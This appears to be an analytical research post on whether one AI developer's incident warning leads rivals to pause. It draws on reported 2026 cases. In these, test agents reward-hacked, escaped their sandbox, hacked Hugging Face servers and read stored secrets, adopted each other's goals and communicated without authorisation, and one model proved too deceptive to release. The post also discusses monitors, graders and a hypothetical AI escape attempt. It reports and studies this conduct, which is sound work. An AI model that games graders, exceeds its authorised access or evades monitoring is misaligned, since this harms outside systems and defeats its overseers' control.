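### From one company's warning to another's pause

A warning at one company can slow another only if the first company discloses it and the second believes it, decides that it applies to its own models and accepts the drawbacks of acting on it.

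A warning is easiest to believe when a company reports its own failure, since it has little reason to exaggerate its negligence. OpenAI's account was also easier to believe because METR and the research group Redwood Research investigated the models' misalignment independently and published their findings on the same day. A warning is harder to believe when it comes from someone who wants something. In the essay that cited the Hugging Face attack as a reason to slow down, Amodei also asked Washington not to sell powerful chips to China. Beijing was dismissive, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Qi (2026), in the state-run Global Times article *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, quoted Chinese experts who saw the American debate as an argument about how to contain China. They may be wrong about Amodei's motives, but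 a Chinese developer has an obvious reason to discount a warning that comes with a request to cut off its chips.

A company that believes the warning may still decide, based on OpenAI's investigation, that its own models are different. The agents ran with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI found that adding the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Of the test tasks discussed on the message board, 93% came from a set of 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. A rival that monitors its tests and removes the impossible tasks could conclude, perhaps correctly, that it is safer.

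The essayist Gwern thinks this problem is built into the idea of a warning shot. In a passage quoted by a commenter on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, Gwern argues that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By definition, nothing terrible happened that time, so anyone who prefers to can call it a minor bug. Gwern was writing about the Bing chatbot's erratic behaviour in 2023, which Microsoft patched fairly quickly.

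Finally, a company may take the warning seriously and respond without slowing down. Within a week of OpenAI's disclosure, dozens of companies led by Nvidia had formed an alliance to build open-source tools for cyberdefence. Many of them also signed a letter urging the US government not to ban open-weight models, as Perrigo (2026) reported in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*. OpenAI and Google signed later, but Anthropic did not. In August, around the time OpenAI announced its slowdown, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a 6,500-word essay on why superintelligent AI should be spread as widely as possible. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* (2026) described the essay as making nearly the opposite case to OpenAI's. Someone who thinks the main danger is a few companies controlling AI won't see much reason to slow down because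 one of those companies briefly lost control of its own system.

A rival slows down only if all four steps go well. If each has a 70% chance, the probability that a single rival slows down is about 24%. In the earlier example, a matching pause by the rival raised the delay to the frontier from 4.3 months to nine, so a 24% chance of one adds a little over a month to the delay on average.

If there are four rivals, each 4.3 months behind, all four must stop for the delay to reach nine months. They all hear the disclosure together, but if each takes the other three steps independently, the chance that all four stop is about 1%, and the average gain is less than two days. These estimates are too low because the companies watch each other. Once three have stopped, the fourth has less to lose by joining them, and its staff may start asking why it hasn't. Still, a single holdout near the frontier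 would undo most of the benefit.

### Why a warning might change little

In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute used the Covid-19 pandemic to judge how governments might respond to a warning about AI. He pointed out that the pandemic had killed tens of millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, yet governments were nowhere near a global ban on gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous. A ban should have been easy, because governments fund much of the research themselves and he thought the only force behind it was a handful of scientists who found it interesting. AI has enormous commercial forces behind it, and the argument for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract, so he saw little reason to expect governments to do better with AI.

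One commenter answered with cases where governments did act, including the response to the September 11 attacks, the repair of the Y2K bug and the Nunn–Lugar programme, which helped secure former Soviet weapons. A defender of Soares replied that AI is a harder problem than any of these, so a government would have to do better than any government ever has. The examples are also weak because in most of them governments spent money on protection, which is much easier than telling a profitable industry to stop.

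The pandemic evidence has since shifted a little against Soares. In May 2025, the Trump administration ordered a pause in federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. But the order came more than five years after the pandemic began and covered only one country's funding. A response that slow would not help an AI developer with a four-month lead.

Companies can move faster than that. Another commenter mentioned a prediction market that put only a 7% chance on a prominent event making mainstream AI capabilities researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028. That estimate looks much too low now that the Hugging Face attack has helped change Amodei's mind about slowing down. This is consistent with Soares's view, since his defender says he had more hope for companies than for governments.

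Buck Shlegeris, of Redwood Research, also doubts that AI companies would slow down. In *Would catching your AIs trying to escape convince AI developers to slow down or undeploy?* (2024), he imagines a developer whose AIs do almost all of its research, and which catches one of them trying to escape. Staff shut the models down and go through the logs, but find nothing that proves a lasting hidden aim. The model may have been confused, or playing the part of a rogue AI. Work has stopped while competitors keep going, so the developer turns the models back on. If the developer that caught the model can dismiss the incident, a rival that has only read about it can do so more easily.

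Others think a blatant enough case would be convincing. One answer to the LessWrong forum question *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* argues that it would be enough to catch a capable model subverting security in a way that only misalignment could explain. It concedes that milder cases probably wouldn't be enough.

The Hugging Face attack falls between the two. OpenAI locked away the model and delayed its frontier reinforcement learning, which is a stronger reaction than one would expect from Shlegeris's story. But stopping also set OpenAI back less than it would have in his story, because people still did a good part of the research, and the explanation was relatively comforting, since the agents were mainly trying to cheat on a test. As companies hand over more of their research to AI, stopping will set them back more, so the summer of 2026 may have been an unusually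 easy time to heed a warning.

How people react to a warning also depends on what they believed beforehand. The post under which Gwern's remark was quoted describes how its author saw a computer talk and took it as a warning, having already spent years thinking about what such a machine would imply. Several earlier warnings had no effect because even the experts disagreed about what they were seeing. *Preparing for a warning shot* concludes that preparation is neglected, especially for ambiguous cases. Developers could prepare by agreeing in advance which findings would count as warnings, so that they don't have to argue about it while one of them is losing ground.

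### Why a warning might slow everyone

Developers train their models in similar ways, so a fault in one company's models is evidence about everyone's. This is the best reason for Amodei's claim that each frontier company should act as if the attack had happened to it.

OpenAI identified four patterns behind the attack: reward hacking, persistence at seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication between agents, and agents adopting each other's goals. None of these is obviously unique to OpenAI. Researchers have known about reward hacking for at least a decade. In one case, a program circled a boat-racing course collecting the same targets instead of finishing the race. OpenAI's agents searched for hidden files and grading code more and more often during training, and training sometimes rewarded them for it. Any company that trains agents on hard tasks with an imperfect grader should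 expect similar behaviour.

Rivals can also check their own models. OpenAI found these patterns by reviewing records of its models' written reasoning and actions, and another developer could search its own records for the same patterns without pausing. If it found them, it would have its own warning, which is harder to dismiss than a competitor's.

When the public fears AI, it doesn't distinguish much between companies, and regulators can act on all of them at once. In August, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compared the mood to a yellow flag in Formula 1, when every driver slows down and nobody may overtake. There was no formal agreement to slow down, but the White House was planning to vet frontier models before wide release. To outsiders it looked like a general slowdown, but they couldn't see what the companies were training, and by November OpenAI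 and Anthropic were again taking turns at the top of the capabilities index.

Politicians were divided. In mid-September, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the United States would lose its edge over China if it had a moratorium, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Martin wrote in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the incidents had made the risk central to public debate, but that competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

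Anthropic eventually slowed part of its work. Its training delay became public on 30 November, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. That was more than four months after OpenAI's disclosure, about as long as the lead in the earlier example. Anthropic had also had its own incidents by then, so we can't attribute the delay to OpenAI's warning alone.

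### Cruise and Three Mile Island

Two older accidents show how differently an industry can respond. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, California's motor vehicle regulator suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of withholding footage of the dragging. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide.

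Cruise's competitor Waymo kept operating. In March 2024, California allowed Waymo to expand to Los Angeles, and by August it was selling 100,000 rides a week. Cruise had corrected the faulty software in November 2023, about five weeks after the accident, but it never restored its driverless taxi service. It had not regained people's trust by the time General Motors stopped funding the business in December 2024.

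The accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, affected the whole US nuclear industry. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open, operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had other reactors by the same manufacturer shut down temporarily and stopped issuing new operating licences for months. It then imposed new requirements on plants nationwide, in areas such as operator training and emergency planning. The industry also founded its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations.

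Babcock & Wilcox, which made the Three Mile Island reactor, had a private warning in September 1977, when the same kind of valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with another of its reactors. The operators made a similar mistake but recovered in time. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox urged the company to tell its other customers how to avoid the mistake, but the advice had not reached Three Mile Island eighteen months later. The lesson spread only after a public accident, even though the industry had a national regulator and nearly identical machines.

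| | Cruise | Three Mile Island |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of other companies' technology | Waymo had its own cars and software | Many plants had similar reactors and training |
| Who acted | A state regulator, against one company | A national regulator, across the industry |
| What others gained by carrying on | Cruise's market | Little, since most utilities had local monopolies |
| Effect on others | Waymo expanded | All had to meet new requirements |

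AI developers share methods, as companies in the nuclear industry do, so a fault at one is likely to exist at the others. But they compete as taxi companies do, so each can gain by carrying on when another pauses.

Both comparisons have limits. Waymo may have been right to continue, since its cars didn't have Cruise's fault and a robotaxi accident injures only a few people. Rising costs and weaker growth in electricity demand had already led American utilities to cancel reactor orders before Three Mile Island, so the accident wasn't the only reason construction slowed. The new rules also applied only in the United States. France kept building reactors, and so did the Soviet Union, where the Chernobyl disaster occurred in 1986.

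### Whether the fix spreads

A warning that slows nobody else could still do some good if the developer that paused finds a fix and others adopt it. In the earlier example, the rival kept going and reached the danger threshold in month 16.3. If the developer that paused took nine months to find a fix, the rival would have 7.3 months to learn about it, apply it and check that it worked. At double the pace, the rival would reach the threshold in month 8.1, before the nine-month fix was ready, but a fix found in three months would still leave it 5.1 months. This gives a developer a reason to find fixes quickly and publish them, even when it has no lead.

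Publishing a fix is easier than applying it to another developer's models. Amodei's "Race to the Top" relies on publishing, and Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's Pachocki promising that the company will continue to share what it learns. OpenAI has described the main parts of its repair. It is expanding its use of graders that judge how a model completed a task as well as whether it did, and that reward the model for stopping when a task is broken. It is also building training tasks that teach agents to distrust unauthorised instructions, including those from other agents. Competitors can take the idea from this description, but they still need to build graders and tasks that suit their own models.

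Some of the fixes take few resources, such as adding the instructions and software from a finished product to an internal test. Monitoring takes more, and OpenAI says its wider security work involved significant cost and delays to frontier research. A company that has fewer chips, or that thinks the attack was only OpenAI's problem, may well adopt the easier measures and skip the rest.

Competitors also can't assume the fix will work as well for them. OpenAI calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But it had improved its monitors using what it learned from the investigation, so they should do well on that attack. They might do worse on a different fault, or on a model whose written reasoning is less honest.

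Open-weight models are the hardest to repair. OpenAI expects some of them to soon match the models that carried out the attack. Their developers can train a fix into the next version, but they can't recall the copies people have already downloaded, and, as Perrigo notes, users can sometimes strip out the safeguards. Each user would also have to set up their own monitoring and secure test environments, and someone who wants to use the model for an attack has no reason to.

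## What happened when OpenAI and Anthropic paused in 2026

By the end of July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each had their own warning to act on, and both stopped some of their training. Until then, the debate about pausing had relied on simulations, written promises and accidents in other industries. The next four months gave the first direct evidence of what happens to the frontier when a leading developer stops, although the stops were partial and most lasted only weeks.

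### The July incidents

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a hacking test. OpenAI had reduced their safeguards to find the limits of what its models could do. Agents that got stuck escaped from their isolated environment and searched other companies' systems for answers. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had never planned to release, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also copied some private data.

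Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

Most of the agents already had the right answer through cheating, but many kept going because they believed that the grader also checked how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so they gained nothing by continuing. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Redwood Research described the agents as chasing a score, with no longer-term scheme. That kind of misalignment is easier to repair. But OpenAI had asked Redwood and METR to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its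 agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026), and the agents spent most of the following week attacking OpenAI's own network.

Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own in July. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reported that the models involved were, too, being tested without their normal safeguards against hacking. In one case, an outside company's test environment was connected to the internet because of a setup mistake. The UK's AI Security Institute separately reported that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it access.

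The two companies' accounts are similar but differ in a way that could matter for the repair. Anthropic said that Mythos 5 had shown "motivated reasoning", deciding early on that it was in a simulation and continuing to believe this after seeing evidence that it was on the real internet. Some of OpenAI's agents recognised that they were attacking a real company, probably without permission, and carried on. Teaching a model to tell a real system from a simulated one should help with Anthropic's problem, but it would do little to stop an agent that already knows its target is real.

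### What each company stopped

The table covers the main pauses and delays that followed. Most of it comes from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own statements. The entry on GPT-6.1 Astra comes from a Reuters report, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

| Pause or delay | Cause | What stopped | What continued | Length | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Hugging Face attack; early signs of Astra's hacking ability | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment | Smaller-scale training and evaluations | Two weeks | Delays to research, with no figure |
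| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement-learning run | The same | The run itself | Smaller-scale training and evaluations | Still on hold on 26 August | No figure |
| Anthropic, disclosed 1 September | Its own July incidents | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models; some hacking tests | Other training | Several weeks, longer for some tasks | Product teams stopped work on new features |
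| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | A research model gained limited internet access | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Sales of existing models | 11 days | No figure |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, reported 28 September | The model fell short in alignment tests | Its planned October release | Work on other models | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead | A flagship release |
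| Anthropic, announced 30 November | A higher standard for security and alignment | Pretraining of its next model | Smaller-scale research; sales of existing models | At least six weeks, to January | More than 100 technical staff moved to other work |

OpenAI's "two-week pause" was part of a longer disruption. Right after the July attack, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more restricted way of running code and checked each type of work separately. On 18 August, many training and evaluation jobs for Astra were still waiting to move to more secure systems, and safety and alignment work had priority. The interruption therefore ranged from almost nothing for some research to much longer than two weeks for other research.

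Anthropic's pause was narrower than OpenAI's. The company stopped reinforcement learning only in the environments it considered riskier, for several weeks, while it added real-time monitoring and strengthened the barriers around its tests. Most of this training had resumed by 1 September. Anthropic also suspended outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and briefly suspended its own. It had moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work, and they had to meet set security goals before returning. Nolan reports that these transfers began in April, three months before the incidents.

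OpenAI's second pause was broader than its first because it covered evaluations as well as training. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported that the company had restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models after barring internet access during frontier training. By November, OpenAI also had a central system that could cut off a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. This should make it easier to limit later pauses to the one job that has gone wrong.

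GPT-6.1 Astra is the only case in the table of a company publicly abandoning a planned release because the finished model was misaligned. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had not met the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI gave up an October launch while a rival was close behind, which companies are often said to be unable to do.

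The last row differs from the others because Anthropic's delay, as Lotz reported, was not a response to an incident or to a credible concern about one. Roon, a popular pseudonymous commentator, had responded to the summer's pauses by asking the companies to act "proactively" next time, before they lost control of anything, and Anthropic did so.

### The repairs took longer than the pauses

OpenAI's August pause ended before the repair was finished. About a month after the company announced the pause, a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A week after a second pause began, news came that GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI's next flagship, had failed its alignment tests. It was still too deceptive to release, although OpenAI had spent the summer training its models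 to be more honest and to stop safely when they got stuck.

This does not prove that the August repair failed. A configuration error is partly a fault in OpenAI's security, and limited internet access is much less serious than an attack on another company. OpenAI had also tightened its standards, so it might have released GPT-6.1 Astra under the old ones. Still, the two-week pause gave the company time to improve its monitoring and barriers, and most of the work on the models' behaviour had to continue after training restarted.

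OpenAI seems to have expected this. In September it said that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place, and that it would probably have to "hit pause" again, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. A company can add safeguards in days. If OpenAI had instead waited until the models stopped trying to get around their restrictions, the pause might have lasted months.

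In the earlier formula, R, the length of the repair, can therefore be much longer than the pause. A company that restarts training halfway through a repair loses less of its lead, and it keeps making its models more capable while it is still trying to fix their misalignment.

### What rivals could see at the time

A competitor can't match a pause it doesn't know about. OpenAI appears to have announced its two-week August pause only after it ended. Anthropic's pause wasn't public at the time either. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that Anthropic first responded to OpenAI's announcement by saying it did not need to slow down. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks after the July incidents.

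Anthropic can defend both statements. It had argued that growing capability gave it no immediate reason to pause as long as its safeguards held, and it stopped a limited set of training tasks after specific incidents. But anyone who read the August statement would have concluded that OpenAI's nearest rival was continuing at full speed. If OpenAI had promised to stay paused only while Anthropic did the same, it might have restarted because of that mistaken impression.

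The September pause was even harder to follow in the news. The Associated Press reported, in a story carried by KQED, that OpenAI decided to pause hours after disclosing on 25 September that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites. OpenAI later said the pause had begun on 20 September. Reports of a restart came on 23 October, about three weeks after OpenAI says the pause ended. A rival relying on the news would have had about six days to join the 11-day pause, and would not have learned that OpenAI had restarted until about three weeks after it did.

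Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions. The dates support that view, because Irving's conditional pause would need much faster and more reliable information than either company gave in the summer and early autumn.

Anthropic's November delay was easier for rivals to match, because the company announced it at least a month before it was due to end. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards but called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". No rival appeared to have announced a matching delay by 5 December, but five days is too short to conclude much from that.

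### What the other developers did

On 11 September, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that, at a company meeting, Altman had discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival developers and accepted that agreement might be hard to reach. OpenAI began its second pause unilaterally nine days after the report.

The companies came closer to agreement on outside evaluators. In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, even if no one else did. Altman backed pacing the next day. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026) reports him saying that the shift towards safety would have drawbacks but would be worth it. According to Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, he also supported independent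 auditors and shared standards, and said pacing did not mean stopping innovation. This is some evidence for Amodei's "Race to the Top", but it is a weak test of whether rivals would match a pause, because letting in an evaluator reduces a company's lead much less than stopping training does.

No developer other than OpenAI and Anthropic is known to have paused. Nolan counted Anthropic as the second leading developer to reveal a training pause, so Google had not announced one by early September. Google, Meta and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, do not appear to have announced one since, and Google was still releasing flagship models during the autumn. Meta's case is more informative because Meta had similar incidents of its own. Axios reported that after the Hugging Face attack Meta, like Anthropic, admitted that its models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing. Meta may have stopped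 some work privately, as Anthropic did at first. If it didn't, then developers do not always slow down after a similar incident of their own.

Several other delays had causes that had little to do with misalignment:

- In June, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve access customer by customer. The reason was security, as Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*, reported, but the request came from outside the company and concerned a release, not training.
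- In September, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because Astra was using so much computing power.
- Z.AI and DeepSeek fell behind schedule in the autumn, which the reports attributed to American restrictions on chips and stronger defences against distillation.

Moonshot did make one change for safety. To limit misuse, it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The new score was still far above the previous model's 33%, and there is no sign that Moonshot delayed the release to make the change.

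RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, suggested that Anthropic had less to fear from a delay of about six weeks because OpenAI's safety problems had already slowed it by that much that autumn, and Chinese developers had started to fall behind. If he is right, OpenAI's pauses helped to slow a rival two months later, without any agreement. Anthropic has given no such reason, and OpenAI's two training pauses add up to only about 25 days. But the idea is plausible, because a company that pauses loses less ground if its nearest competitor has also lost time.

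### The frontier through the autumn

The best public models improved quickly throughout these months. The table gives the leading scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Date | Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 159 |
| Released by 11 September | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 169 |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 174 |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | About level with Fable 5.2 |

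Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, the same pace as in the earlier examples. At that pace, the best score would have risen from 159 in late May to about 165 by 9 November, but it reached 174. Epoch AI revises its scores as it adds results, which may explain part of the difference but probably not most of it, since Epoch AI also found that Fable 5.2 had beaten the trend.

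Chinese developers also kept releasing models. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, the same day OpenAI confirmed it had resumed training. In mid-November, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max and claimed it rivalled Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). Alibaba did not release the weights. Neither model took the lead on Epoch AI's index, so the releases are stronger evidence that followers were still advancing than that the frontier was.

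This is consistent with the argument's third premise, that competitors keep improving their models during a repair. The closest case in 2026 to the situation the argument describes is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back after finding it misaligned. Six weeks after the news broke, Anthropic took the record. OpenAI matched it about a week later with a different model, so the public frontier rose by five points while OpenAI had no new top model.

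Nobody outside OpenAI knows how GPT-6.1 Astra would have scored, so it would be wrong to conclude that the company lost its lead because it behaved responsibly. Astra might have beaten 169 by only a point or two, in which case Anthropic would still have taken the record on the same day. OpenAI also recovered quickly, as expected when a company withholds a release but keeps working on the next model.

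### Why the scores can't isolate the effect of the pauses

The frontier clearly kept growing during the pauses, but it is hard to tell whether they slowed it, mainly because any effect would have been tiny. Even if OpenAI's two training pauses had stopped all of its progress for the full 25 days, it would have lost about one point on the index at a pace of 14 points a year, or about two at twice that pace. In May, the index's margins of error overlapped heavily even for models four points apart, so an effect of one or two points would be practically impossible to detect. The real effect must have been smaller, since much of OpenAI's research continued.

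The August pause also came too late to change much about how capable GPT-6 Astra was. By 7 August, OpenAI had already tested Astra enough to conclude that its hacking ability might be critical, and the model was on sale by 11 September, so much of its training must have taken place before the pause. The pause could have postponed the launch by a couple of weeks or removed a little of the final training. Timing probably also limited the effect on the November models, which the companies would have begun pretraining well before release. Holding back OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement-learning run might have made more of a difference, because that run hadn't started, but it isn't clear which later model, if any, it was supposed to produce.

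Both companies also had more chips as the year went on, and AI was doing more of their research. If these changes raised the pace from 14 points a year to about 30 while the pauses lowered it slightly, the scores would show only a sharp net rise. The index is therefore consistent both with a supporter's claim that the frontier would have grown even faster without the pauses and with a critic's claim that the pauses did nothing.

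One way around this is to compare the companies that paused with those that didn't. In mid-November, OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both paused, were level at the top of the index, and Google, which had announced no pause, was not. This is probably because the developers with the most capable agents are the first whose agents could cause a serious incident, and so have the most reason to pause, rather than because pausing makes a company more successful. On this explanation, OpenAI and Anthropic were already ahead, and their pauses were too short to change that.

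The 2026 pauses count against the fear that any pause means losing the race. OpenAI stopped training twice and abandoned a flagship model within about three months, yet it was level with the leader by mid-November. Both companies paused while reportedly preparing for trillion-dollar share sales. Nolan thought they were now competing to look the most concerned about safety, without slowing so much that customers left for a better model. If so, short pauses may have been good for business, which makes them a poor guide to how the companies would behave if a fix took six months.

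Published scores also exclude unreleased models such as GPT-6.1 Astra. If OpenAI's pauses slowed progress on its internal models in September, the effect might not appear in any public score until well into 2027, and later changes would probably have hidden it by then.

Anthropic's pretraining delay will take even longer to show up in a model's score. Fable 5.2 was already out when the company announced the delay, and the affected model will not begin training until January at the earliest. Pretraining will then take months, followed by reinforcement learning and testing. At 14 points a year, a six-week delay amounts to 1.6 points even if Anthropic makes up none of the time, and Lifland's model puts the eventual delay to dangerous capabilities at only two or three days. Outsiders could better judge whether the delay was real by checking when Anthropic starts the training run, and how many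 chips it uses in the meantime, than by waiting for the model's score.

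## Whether a developer should pause alone

The pauses of 2026 were so short and partial that neither company had to choose between fixing its models and keeping up with its rivals. A full pause of several months would force that choice. Whether a company should pause alone depends partly on how its rivals would respond, and partly on whether a careful company does more good at the frontier or away from it. People who broadly agree that AI could be catastrophic spent much of the autumn arguing about both questions.

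### Two versions of the race

Suppose two equally capable companies each choose whether to pause for a few months or keep racing. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is the company's payoff and the second is its rival's. The numbers are only illustrative.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company pauses** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **Company races** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If the rival pauses, the company gets 5 by racing and 4 by pausing. If the rival races, the company gets 2 by racing and 0 by pausing. Racing is best whatever the rival does, and the rival reasons the same way. Both race and get 2, although each would have got 4 if both had paused. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and reassuring each company about the other's intentions doesn't solve it.

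The second game lowers one payoff. Racing against a paused rival is now worth 3 instead of 5.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company pauses** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Company races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Now each company prefers to pause if the other does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can each catch a hare alone but must work together to catch a stag. If a company thinks its rival will pause with probability *p*, pausing is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so it should pause only if *p* is above two-thirds. Two companies that would both like to pause may keep racing because neither thinks the other is likely enough to pause.

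Which game a company is playing can depend on how dangerous it thinks its own model is. Suppose winning safely is worth 5, both companies pausing is worth 4, and a catastrophe is worth 0. A company that sees a 40% chance of its own model causing a catastrophe values racing against a paused rival at 5 × 0.6 = 3. That is less than 4, so it is in the second game. If it puts the chance below 20%, racing is worth more than 4, and it is in the first. If only one company is worried, the other races regardless, and the worried one expects this and races too.

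A higher payoff for pausing alone also reduces how confident the company must be that its rival will join. If the company can raise that payoff from 0 to 1 in the second game, perhaps by continuing to sell its products, it needs to be only 50% confident. If it can raise the payoff above 2, it should pause whatever the rival does. That would describe a company whose own model poses most of the danger.

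### More rivals and better information

These tables have only two players and treat racing as a yes-or-no choice. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams that differ in ability, each of which chooses a level of precaution between 0 and 1. Precaution slows a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus precaution wins. The probability that the winner's AI is safe equals the precaution it took. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams.

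If everyone knows everyone's ability, the leading team takes this much precaution, up to a maximum of 1:

precaution = lead / enmity

For example, a leader that is 0.2 ahead, with enmity of 0.5, chooses a precaution of 0.4. If it chose 0.5, the second team could win by choosing slightly under 0.3. That team would prefer a 30% chance of its own safe win, worth 0.3, to a 50% chance of the leader's safe win, worth 0.25. At 0.4, the second team gains nothing by undercutting the leader. A larger lead therefore lets the leader take more precaution, while a leader in a close race can take little.

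Adding teams makes the race closer on average. The next table gives the average chance of disaster with maximum enmity and abilities spread at random between 0 and 1.

| Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's ability | Everyone knows every team's ability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

The risks are this high because the example assumes that teams consider a rival's win as bad as a disaster, so only the direction of the changes matters. Information about the teams' positions increases the risk because a leader that knows a rival is just behind gives up nearly all its precautions, while a team unsure of its position has less reason to give up so many. According to *Racing to the precipice*, extra teams and enmity between teams are especially harmful when taking risks helps a team more than skill does.

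In the model, the leader's departure can raise or lower the winner's precaution, depending on the gaps between the teams. Suppose three teams have abilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, with full enmity. The leader takes a precaution of 0.1. If it leaves, the second team leads by 0.4 and can take four times as much precaution. But if the abilities were 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, the leader's departure would cut the winner's precaution from 0.3 to 0.1. A company that is level with one rival and well ahead of the others is closer to the first case.

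The result about information complicates proposals for companies to match each other's pauses, since they would need to know more about each other. But a company can know that its rival has stopped training without knowing how capable the rival's best model is. Outside evaluators could report that training has stopped and keep the model's capabilities confidential.

### The argument against stopping alone

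Scott Alexander's term SURA, "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", covers three demands. Companies worried about misalignment should stop even if they expect others to continue. Their worried employees should quit, including those who work on alignment. Worried countries should restrict AI even if other countries race ahead.

In *Against SURA*, Alexander objects to treating these as the only ethical course. Mowshowitz, a critic, summarises the case as a choice about two plans. Plan A is a global pause, and Plan C is what happens without one. The argument runs roughly like this:

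1. A global pause would be best, and people should work for it.
2. It probably won't happen, so much of the hope for a good outcome rests on Plan C.
3. Plan C goes better if the leading companies take misalignment seriously.
4. Companies that stop alone, or lose their most worried staff, make Plan C less likely to work.
5. This harm outweighs anything that stopping alone adds to the chance of a global pause.

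Alexander wants the careful companies to pause. His first choice is a pause that includes governments, and his second is one the companies agree on among themselves. The second would let them use their joint lead over everyone else.

The first two premises are probably true. Mowshowitz accepts the second and considers it Alexander's strongest point, though he respects people who think alignment is nearly hopeless under Plan C. In their view, weakening that plan would lose very little. He disagrees with Alexander mainly about the last two premises. He agrees that Plan C would suffer if everyone careful stopped, but he expects that a reasonable amount of pressure to stop would help both plans.

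### Irving's conditional pause

Irving disputes the fourth premise by defining a pause differently. He thinks Alexander refuted a weak version of a unilateral pause and admitted this well into his post. Under Irving's version, a company would reassign its researchers instead of firing them, so it would keep its staff and income and could resume competing if no other company paused. In the second game above, this raises the payoff for pausing alone, so the company can justify a pause with less confidence that its rival will pause too.

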